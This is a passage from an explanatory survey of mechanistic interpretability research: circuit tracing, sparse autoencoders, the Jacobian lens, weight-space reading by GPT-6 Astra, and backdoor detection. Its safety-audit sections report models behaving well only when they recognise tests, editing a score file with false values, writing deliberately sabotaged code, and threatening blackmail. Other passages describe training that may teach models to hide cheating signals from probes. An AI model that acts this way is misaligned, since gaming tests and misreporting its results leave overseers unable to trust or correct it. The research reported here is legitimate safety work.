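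They then retrained GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder with the size of the possible error as part of its loss. This cut the proven upper limit on the error by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9, which makes each explanation shorter. The calculations took a median of about 1.4 minutes per example and layer on a laptop. So far the guarantees hold for one layer at a time. Joining them into a proof about all of GPT-2 would require the region at layer 6 to be about five times larger.

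Even after retraining, the researchers could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive. GPT-2 itself may be the cause. Its prediction of the next token changed for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym, and when a model's computation changes, a faithful dictionary should show different features. A substitution can also change a sentence's meaning, because a word with several meanings has different synonyms for each. The overlap figures therefore reflect both errors in the dictionary and real changes in the model. The error bounds are better evidence about faithfulness, because they compare the reconstruction with the model's activations at the same point.

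### Partial tools or full understanding

In late 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda had already told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress badly. It tracked how much error remained at a given level of sparsity, but did not know how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. The team now starts from a measurable safety-related task and tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and probes.

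Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. This showed the researchers that their test was misleading, even though they had no full account of the model. The subtraction only partly removed the recognition, so the 8% may be too low.

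In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal, speaking for himself, not his team. He compares partial methods to hunting for a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which quickly exposes wrong assumptions. He also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works.

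Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible". He writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests that researchers can devise. One demanding test is to replace a model's activations with ones predicted from the written explanations and check that the model performs as well as before. He therefore favours measuring progress with weaker tests and gradually making them harder. As evidence that progress is possible, he notes that his team can now explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas a 2022 explanation of a similar behaviour needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. But his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one.

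One reply to Gao's essay argues that a model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, it argues, because a fully reliable answer requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change it. This is a version of the worry that a model may have no short explanation, and neither side has evidence that settles it. The practical disagreement is narrower, since Nanda's team does not want ambitious work to stop and the reply's author supports most of it too.

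Another reply to the pragmatic programme is that developers who optimise a model against an internal signal may teach it to hide the signal instead of changing its behaviour. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a Goodfire paper of 5 November 2026 that tried this kind of training. The company gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to look almost every time. When Goodfire used a probe for cheating to penalise them, the rate fell to nearly zero. The effect carried over to chess problems, where models trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time and models penalised on maths looked less than 1% of the time.

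This is a good result for the pragmatic programme, because a simple probe changed behaviour on a new task without anyone explaining how the models play chess. But Goodfire's models were only about 1/300 the size of the largest current ones, and the penalty can shift the pattern to a part of the network where the probe no longer detects it. Thomas Fel, one of the paper's authors, told Booth that recalibrating the probe could let it detect the pattern again, and that more sophisticated statistical tools could find combinations of signals that simpler probes had missed. In these experiments the researchers could also count how often a model opened the file. For deception there may be nothing comparable to count, so a weaker signal could mean either that the model deceives less or that the probe has stopped working.

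## Circuit tracing in Claude: following one computation through a production model

Even a reliable dictionary of features doesn't show how the features affect one another as the model produces an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing these effects and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024.

### A readable stand-in for the MLP layers

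An autoencoder can list the features active before and after an MLP layer, but the two lists do not show which earlier features caused which later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP layers with a transcoder, whose features imitate what the layers compute.

Theirs was a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

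a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D(1→ℓ) a₁ + D(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the approximation of the MLP output. E and D are tables of weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with an autoencoder, training penalises both errors and active features.

Letting features write to later layers makes the explanations shorter. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary one-layer transcoders gave a path of seven features that all meant Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it can hide steps that the real model takes. Here it leaves out how features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other from layer to layer in the longer version.

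Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The team excluded easy tokens by testing only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

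### From a prompt to a graph

A stand-in that often gives a different answer cannot explain the original's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues corrected it separately for each prompt. They ran the real model, recorded the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at every layer and position, and added these differences back as fixed *error terms*. They also copied the attention weightings and the rescaling factors from the real run and held them constant.

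The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. This would be true even with a very bad transcoder, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

The benefit of fixing all this is that features now influence each other linearly. If feature s has activation a_s, its direct influence on a later feature t is

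a_s × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) depends on the prompt but not on the activations of the other features. Adding up the influences on t gives its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, that a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2, and that an error term contributes −0.2. The total is 2 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 3, and two-thirds of it comes from "Texas".

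An *attribution graph* draws the features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs as nodes, with these influences as links. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They measure each link as a share of everything entering the next node and multiply the shares along each path. If "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 40% of the input to the output, the path counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With all the shares in a table A, the total over paths of every length is

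A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning the nodes with little total influence on the output typically removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. A person then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones by hand, because no automatic method the team tried could make all the necessary groupings.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Haiku could have reached the same answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by recalling an answer memorised from a similar sentence in its training data.

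The graph contained the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promote naming a capital. That group and the Texas features together activated "say Austin". The model also used a shortcut that did not depend on the intermediate step, so the two explanations were not mutually exclusive.

The graph describes the stand-in, so the team tested its explanation on the real model. They had fixed their labels and groups beforehand, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

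In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped one state for another inside the model. They first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph that went through California to Sacramento. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, this swap would not have produced California's capital.

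The swap shows that the model can use an intermediate representation of the state to choose the capital, but not how much of the original answer came from that representation and how much from the shortcut. Some other swaps needed stronger interventions, particularly when the replacement was not a US state.

*ADAG* (2026) notes that Arora and colleagues later traced very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from another company. Finding similar circuits in two separately trained models makes it less likely that the one in Haiku is an accident of its training or of one team's transcoder.

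### Planned rhymes and parallel sums

Haiku writes one token at a time, but it can represent possible rhymes for the end of a line before it starts writing that line. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. It then wrote a line that ended with "rabbit".

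When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the next line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words in the line to fit. The same kind of intervention at other positions had no effect. They also added features for a chosen word in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan ahead or the transcoder lacked features for some of the words.

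For 36 + 59, the graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers.

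This is less tidy than the rotation method in the small modular addition network, but the two descriptions may be compatible. Ameisen and colleagues mention concurrent research that found a clock-like representation of numbers in language models, and they regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of it.

When asked how it had got 95, Haiku said it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for that longer conversation contained the same parallel features as before and no sign of the school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process. A model can therefore describe a sensible method that gives the right answer but isn't the one it used.

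### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so understanding it takes considerable time and effort. Cutting the graph for one acronym-completion prompt from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58.

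The error terms are a bigger problem. They influence other nodes, but the graph does not show what produces them. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This is a serious weakness in a safety tool, because attackers often use unusual text on purpose.

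The graphs also omit part of the computation because the method takes attention weightings as given. When asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku chose B. The graph traced this choice to a feature, active on "1945", that responds to text following "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on the attention weightings. The team writes that this limitation makes its graphs essentially useless in many cases.

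A graph can also miss a feature whose inactivity matters, because by default it includes only active features. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku invents facts about someone, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, which required already suspecting what to look for.

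Even when a graph is complete, the real model may work differently. In tests, a link's influence in the graph predicted fairly well how much one feature would change when the researchers switched off another, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed both the stand-in and the real model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. The differences then grew from layer to layer, as tolerable errors in single layers accumulated, which also happens in the compact proofs for small networks.

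Finally, a graph explains a single prompt, and it is difficult to generalize from it to a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. As with autoencoders, larger dictionaries split features more finely, which reduced the unexplained error but made it harder to find a mechanism that covers many prompts.

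Arithmetic was an encouraging exception. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active just before the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So this part of the mechanism carries over to text that doesn't look like a sum. Nobody yet knows in detail how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

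### Words that a model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for one kind of activity rather than trying to trace every step. This activity makes a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later, whether or not it ends up saying it.

Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures what happens when the residual stream at some layer changes slightly. For layer ℓ, it averages the effect on the final layer over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

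J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at position t, and t′ is t or a later position. To read an activation h_ℓ, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales the result and uses the model's final weight matrix to score every token.

The averaging removes effects specific to one context. Suppose a small change raises the score of "spider" by 3, 2 and 4 in three contexts, and changes the score of "rabbit" by 6, −5 and −1. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens associates the change with "spider" but not with "rabbit".

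Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at once. The team uses the name *J-space* for the activity that a small number of them can describe. The limit on that number is somewhat arbitrary, but the definition needs one. There are more words than dimensions, so without a limit the directions could describe any activity, and in many different ways.

The experiments resemble the Texas swap. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens but not in the prompt or the answer. Replacing its pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in four questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for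 China. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same edit should have changed at most one answer.

Some uses of the same information do not go through the J-space. When the model was given a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed which language it named, and changed its example of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

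Removing the most active J-space patterns reduced the model's performance on multi-step reasoning almost to zero, but the model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Damage to the whole network would have affected those tasks too.

These results show that the model holds some intermediate conclusions in a shared, readable form and uses them in later steps. This is useful progress on what the parts represent, but it explains much less of the algorithm. The lens can show "spider", but not how the model got from webs to spiders or from spiders to eight. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's activity. The lens finds only concepts that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, so a word's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model is not using the idea.

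The name "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts selected information to many specialised systems. Gurnee and colleagues claim only some of the same functions for Claude's workspace, and they take no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has such experience. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), says that the research was still changing during their exchanges with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement was therefore closer to peer review than to an independent replication.

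### Internal evidence in safety audits

Most safety tests of new models measure behavior, but Anthropic has started to use evidence from inside the model as well. In the audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. Anthropic reports that "realistic" appeared in the lens as the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. The company takes "realistic" as a probable sign that the model was trying to make the figures look plausible.

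The edit was visible without the lens, so the lens added only information about the model's intention, and that information depends on how one interprets a single word. A comparison with models that Anthropic trained to misbehave is stronger evidence. One of these models wrote subtly sabotaged code. At the start of its reply to an ordinary coding request, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud", while it showed nothing similar in an unmodified model. But the researchers knew which model sabotaged code, whereas an auditor would have to interpret such words without knowing that.

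Internal evidence can also show that a behavioural test is misleading, as it did in the earlier work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a staged scenario, the model learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and it never attempted blackmail. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour in the original test was therefore poor evidence of how it would act if it believed the situation was real.

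### Why long agent runs are harder to explain

What researchers can explain has grown more slowly than what models can do. An attribution graph explains one token, so a reply of 300 tokens would need 300 graphs. An agent, a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser, can write far more than 300 tokens, and each step depends on what happened earlier.

Automation has reduced the labour. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write variations on a prompt, which help identify what each feature responds to. *ADAG* groups and describes the parts of a circuit automatically. The probe prompting paper and *ADAG* still used the question about Dallas or similar ones as examples. Questions with known answers are useful for checking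 a new tool, but relying on them also shows how short the best-understood behaviours are.

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to explain a simple failure on live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of possible actions on the page, but it sometimes chose one that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 300 tasks of at most ten steps each, and 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were invented.

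A linear probe could predict these mistakes before the model wrote anything, with a score of 0.80 (guessing scores 0.5). Pushing the activations along a direction found by a probe corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, if about 33 of 100 actions were invented, the method would fix 28 and break five. That would make the agent much more reliable but would not explain the mistakes. When the researchers changed only the format of the action list, the method lost much of its effect, so the direction partly reflected how the list was written.

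Attempts to find the parts of the model responsible did worse. The best combination of changes to attention heads and MLP layers fixed 8.9% of the invented actions. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text yielded no features that clearly explained them.

The Dallas method is hard to apply to agents because it compares two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they mention Dallas or Oakland. Two steps in an agent's run usually involve different pages, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by taking the valid action the agent had chosen and removing it from the list, but the agent then invented an action only 38% of the time, and after one step the two runs were no longer comparable. No benchmark exists for mechanistic explanations of agents, and to build one, researchers would first have to define what counts as a correct explanation of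 such a failure.

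## Reading the weights themselves: parameter decomposition and GPT-6 Astra

Features, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens all describe activations, so what researchers find with them depends on the input text. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular nonsense word. Until a researcher happens to type that word, the activations may show nothing unusual. But the backdoor has to be somewhere in the weights. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) points out that the weights and architecture together fully determine what a network does on every possible input.

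### Why a single weight means little

The same function can have many different sets of weights. Take a network with two inputs, p and q, two ReLU neurons and one output. These three versions of it give the same output for every p and q:

| Version | First neuron's contribution | Second neuron's contribution | Output for p = 3, q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 · ReLU(2p − q) | −1 · ReLU(p + q) | 6 − 7 = −1 |
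| Neurons swapped | −1 · ReLU(p + q) | 3 · ReLU(2p − q) | −7 + 6 = −1 |
| First neuron rescaled | 0.3 · ReLU(20p − 10q) | −1 · ReLU(p + q) | 6 − 7 = −1 |

Swapping the neurons makes no difference because the order of a sum doesn't matter. Rescaling makes no difference either, because ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z), so multiplying the weights into a neuron by ten and dividing the weight out of it by ten cancel out. The weight from p to the first neuron is 2, 1 or 20, depending on the version. In the modular addition network, the 512 neurons can be arranged in more than 10^1,166 orders without changing any answer.

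These symmetries are fairly easy to account for. A researcher can ignore the order of the neurons and multiply the weights along each path, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 in the original and 20 × 0.3 = 6 after rescaling. Weights that have several functions are harder to handle. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

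### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition tries to separate those jobs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the attribution-based version in January 2025. It writes all of a network's weights, θ, as a sum of components that each have the same shape as the whole network:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The triangle of three features in two neurons, which illustrated superposition, is a convenient example. Its weights are:

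| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Second neuron | 0 | √3/2 | −√3/2 |

A good decomposition has three components, each with one of these columns and zeros everywhere else. When only A is active, the first component produces the activations (1, 0) and the other two add nothing. Each component handles only one feature, even though both neurons respond to several.

The method has to find such components without being told the features. It starts with random ones and trains them to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights. Each must be simple, in the sense that a few short lists of numbers are enough to reconstruct its tables. And only a few of them should be necessary for any one input. To judge which ones matter for an input, the method estimates each component's influence on the output y from slopes:

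influence of P_c ≈ sum over all weights i of (∂y/∂θ_i) × P_c,i

It then runs the network with only the most influential components and penalises any change in the output.

The researchers tried this on three toy models: the superposition model, a network that has to compute more functions than it has neurons, and a network that spreads each function over two layers. They knew roughly what the right components should be for each model, and the method largely found them. But it took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings.

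Stochastic parameter decomposition, from June 2025, made the method more robust. Its components are smaller, each consisting of one list of numbers that reads from a layer's input and another that writes to its output. A small extra network predicts how important each component is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the component by

g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength, and the output should stay the same either way. This directly tests whether a component is unnecessary. A slope predicts only the effect of a small change, so it can be misleading about what happens when a component disappears.

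The 2025 version could handle slightly larger toy models than its predecessor, but these were still very far from commercial language models. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters* still described an interpretable way to divide up the weights of ordinary models as something the field had yet to develop.

### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also try to train a network that is less tangled from the start, rather than untangle a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron could exchange information with only a few others. Gao drew on this work when he defended the goal of full understanding.

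The team looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary ones, with few or no zero weights) with comparable loss. When the team deleted a circuit's few nodes and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed, so the network had no adequate backup elsewhere.

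*Individual Parameters* tested single weights in such models and found that people can explain a large fraction of the weights one at a time, which is not true of dense models. The many zero weights count toward that fraction because they need no explanation, but people could also explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights.

Both kinds of model are transformers with a similar loss, so at least part of the opacity comes from how people train networks. Researchers don't yet know whether a sparse model can be both readable and capable. According to t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, Gao considers his sparse model at most as capable as GPT-1, a model from 2018, although nobody had compared them directly. A sparse network as capable as the best models of 2026 might need far larger circuits.

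The team also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that convert the activations of one into those of the other. Researchers could then study the dense model through a sparse one, but as with the transcoders in circuit tracing, they would have to check that both models compute their answers in the same way.

### Giving the numbers to GPT-6 Astra

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which they class as a blog post. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, the weights of much smaller networks and asked it to explain them, repair them or write new ones. Kundu (2026) summarises the eight experiments in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, and Willison (2026) calls the post "paper-shaped" in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*.

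Four of the networks played simple video games. Astra named all four games, including Pong, from the printed weights alone, with no tools and no list of candidates. It also identified whether each of three image generators drew circles, squares or triangles, but it mistook the filled shapes for outlines. It failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights which of two small language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter its users). When given the models' attention patterns, which are activations, it succeeded on all three pairs it tried.

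Most of these results rest on one to four attempts, and Kundu found no stated grading rules. He also lists no controls, but researchers at the Alan Turing Institute describe one in which the MIT team shuffled a network's weights.

### What Astra reads in a game network

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, the Turing team (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) spent three days repeating and extending the work. Astra named the right game in all 12 attempts, but its accuracy fell to chance when the team shuffled the numbers within each table. Unlike swapping whole neurons, this shuffling destroys the network's function, so the drop shows that Astra was not just guessing a likely game.

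Willison got Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to interpret one of the networks, but a single success can be misleading. Goworek and colleagues found that over 132 attempts the model named the right game 38% of the time, compared with 15% for shuffled weights.

Most of what Astra read was in the first layer. The game networks see a 10 × 10 grid, with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. For a weight in the first layer, gradient descent uses the slope

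∂L/∂w = (input) × (slope of the loss at the neuron)

If nothing ever appears in a cell, its input is always 0, so its weight keeps its small starting value. The large weights therefore mark where objects appeared in training, such as the bottom row for the paddle in Breakout and a column for the paddle in Pong. People can see these patterns too by plotting the weights as a heatmap, which takes a few lines of code.

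To test whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original study. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but incorrectly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the movements well but never mentioned the firing, and it called the game Frogger in all three runs.

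It did better in one of three runs on a game in which "up" and "down" fire shots. It noticed that the player never leaves the middle row even though both actions have strong weights, and inferred that they must do something other than move the player.

Kundu removed the layout by using networks that read the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory. Claude Opus 5.5 still identified the game correctly in 14 of 20 attempts, though published lists of what each byte means may have helped. He also asked it which language each of three small text models had learned. The correct answers were Python, Japanese in Latin letters, and English, but it answered English in all 15 runs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes what another model did in such tests as "local arithmetic plus priors".

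Even small networks can be too hard to read without a visible layout. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites Liu and Yang's finding that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. The game networks had about 17,000 weights.

### Writing a network as a program

In the writing experiments, Astra received a game's rules and source code but could not train or run anything. Its Breakout network scored 517 points, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million training steps. On two other games, its networks beat ones trained for 100 million steps but lost to ones trained for 500 million. Goworek and colleagues think the trained networks were probably a weak comparison, since other researchers have reached about 679 on Breakout with better training. Those scores may not be directly comparable,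 however.

The Turing team's three attempts at Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra could not have copied a network from memory, because its networks did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that the team had made up.

Astra had turned a short program into weights. Only 815 of the first Breakout network's 20,486 weights were nonzero. Its neurons track the ball's direction, predict the column where it will land, and move the paddle there, ignoring the bricks. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated one of the Turing team's Breakout networks back into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

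That is very close to a full explanation, and a person can read it. A trained network of the same shape uses nearly all its weights, so the shape itself does not make a network opaque. But this method depends on having a program to start from, and nobody has a short list of rules for recognising handwriting. When Goworek and colleagues asked for networks that read handwritten digits, Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit got 82%, and ordinary training got 97%.

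### Two repairs for one fault

The repair that attracted the most attention was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that tended to repeat itself until it reached its length limit. Astra had a Python workspace and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. It traced the repetition to a direction that MLP layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream, and subtracted this direction from the output weights of 64 neurons in each layer. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The Russian business site Инк reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

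The model's score on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, while the share of answers that reached the limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%. The edit mostly let the model finish its answers. Astra could not do the same for Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself.

Kundu gave the same task to Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the maths score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% with a different edit. It changed the output end of the model instead of the looping direction, making some tokens more or less likely and scaling the scores of all of them. A model chooses each token with a probability proportional to e^score. If two tokens score 2 and 0, the first is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. Halving both scores lowers this to e ≈ 2.7, so the model chooses its most likely token less often and is less likely to get stuck. Raising the model's "temperature" setting has the same effect as this scaling, without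 editing any weights. The scaling alone brought the maths score to about 21–22%.

Two very different edits fixed the same fault, so the improved score can't confirm Astra's account of what caused it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* makes the related point that a model may find a good edit by searching instead of by understanding the network. Astra's account could still be right, but confirming it would require tests like the Texas swap, where the researchers predicted a specific new answer.

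Larger edits are also risky. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for this kind of work, found that models still lack the precision to patch or compress large language models without serious damage elsewhere.

### Finding a poisoned model

Takehi and colleagues hoped that AI systems could one day find hidden problems in a model without running it. To test this, Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of the models so that a secret keyword made them write gibberish. Astra had to say which of two models was poisoned. It could read the weights as text but could not run any code.

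It was right in all 10 runs when the poison was part of training from the start. When the team added the poison afterwards, it was right in 7 of 10. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

In the 10 successful runs, Astra's explanation was wrong. It noticed that the poisoned model had learned something about special tokens that rarely occur in normal text, and mistook them for the secret keyword. The tokens probably came from the gibberish, which the team had drawn from the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded, also wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early. Someone who checked only whether Astra had picked the right model would have overestimated how much it understood.

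### When only a machine can follow the explanation

The networks Astra found and fixed flaws in were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times. Fazl Barez, the first author of the 2026 survey of the field, told the newspaper that Astra can probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people. Some evidence supports this. When Astra analysed small text models, it used a known method for finding attention heads that copy earlier text, although nobody had mentioned the method to it. Neel Nanda likewise described the results as surprisingly capable old-school interpretability research.

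If Barez is right, AI systems could still do much of the work of interpretability, since inspecting millions of features is repetitive. It would be less clear whether they could explain networks for which people have no working method.

If a later system explains such a network, people may not need to follow how it found the explanation. A good explanation could be like the prime factors of a large number, hard to find but easy to check. For example, anyone can run the Python version of the Breakout network and compare its moves with the original's. A proof like those of Gross and colleagues is even safer, because its guarantee holds even if the explanation is mistaken. An edit is harder to check than such an explanation, because it may pass every test people think of and still change the model's behaviour on an input nobody tried.

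An AI system could also produce an accurate explanation that is too long for anyone to read and that no computer can check quickly. People would then have to decide whether to trust the system, perhaps by testing it on models with faults they had planted. Goworek and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They gave Astra pairs of adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model. One adapter in each pair contained a backdoor. Astra picked the right one in 30 of 64 attempts, about what guessing would achieve, and never identified the backdoor's keyword or what it did.

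## Complexity proofs: how hard it is to find a circuit

Astra did no better than guessing at finding the backdoors in those adapters. A better system might find them, or the task might be too hard for any system. Complexity theory addresses the second possibility by studying how much work a problem requires, whatever the method.

### Questions that no program can answer

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints "yes". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

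The proof for this example is short. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program prints "yes". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

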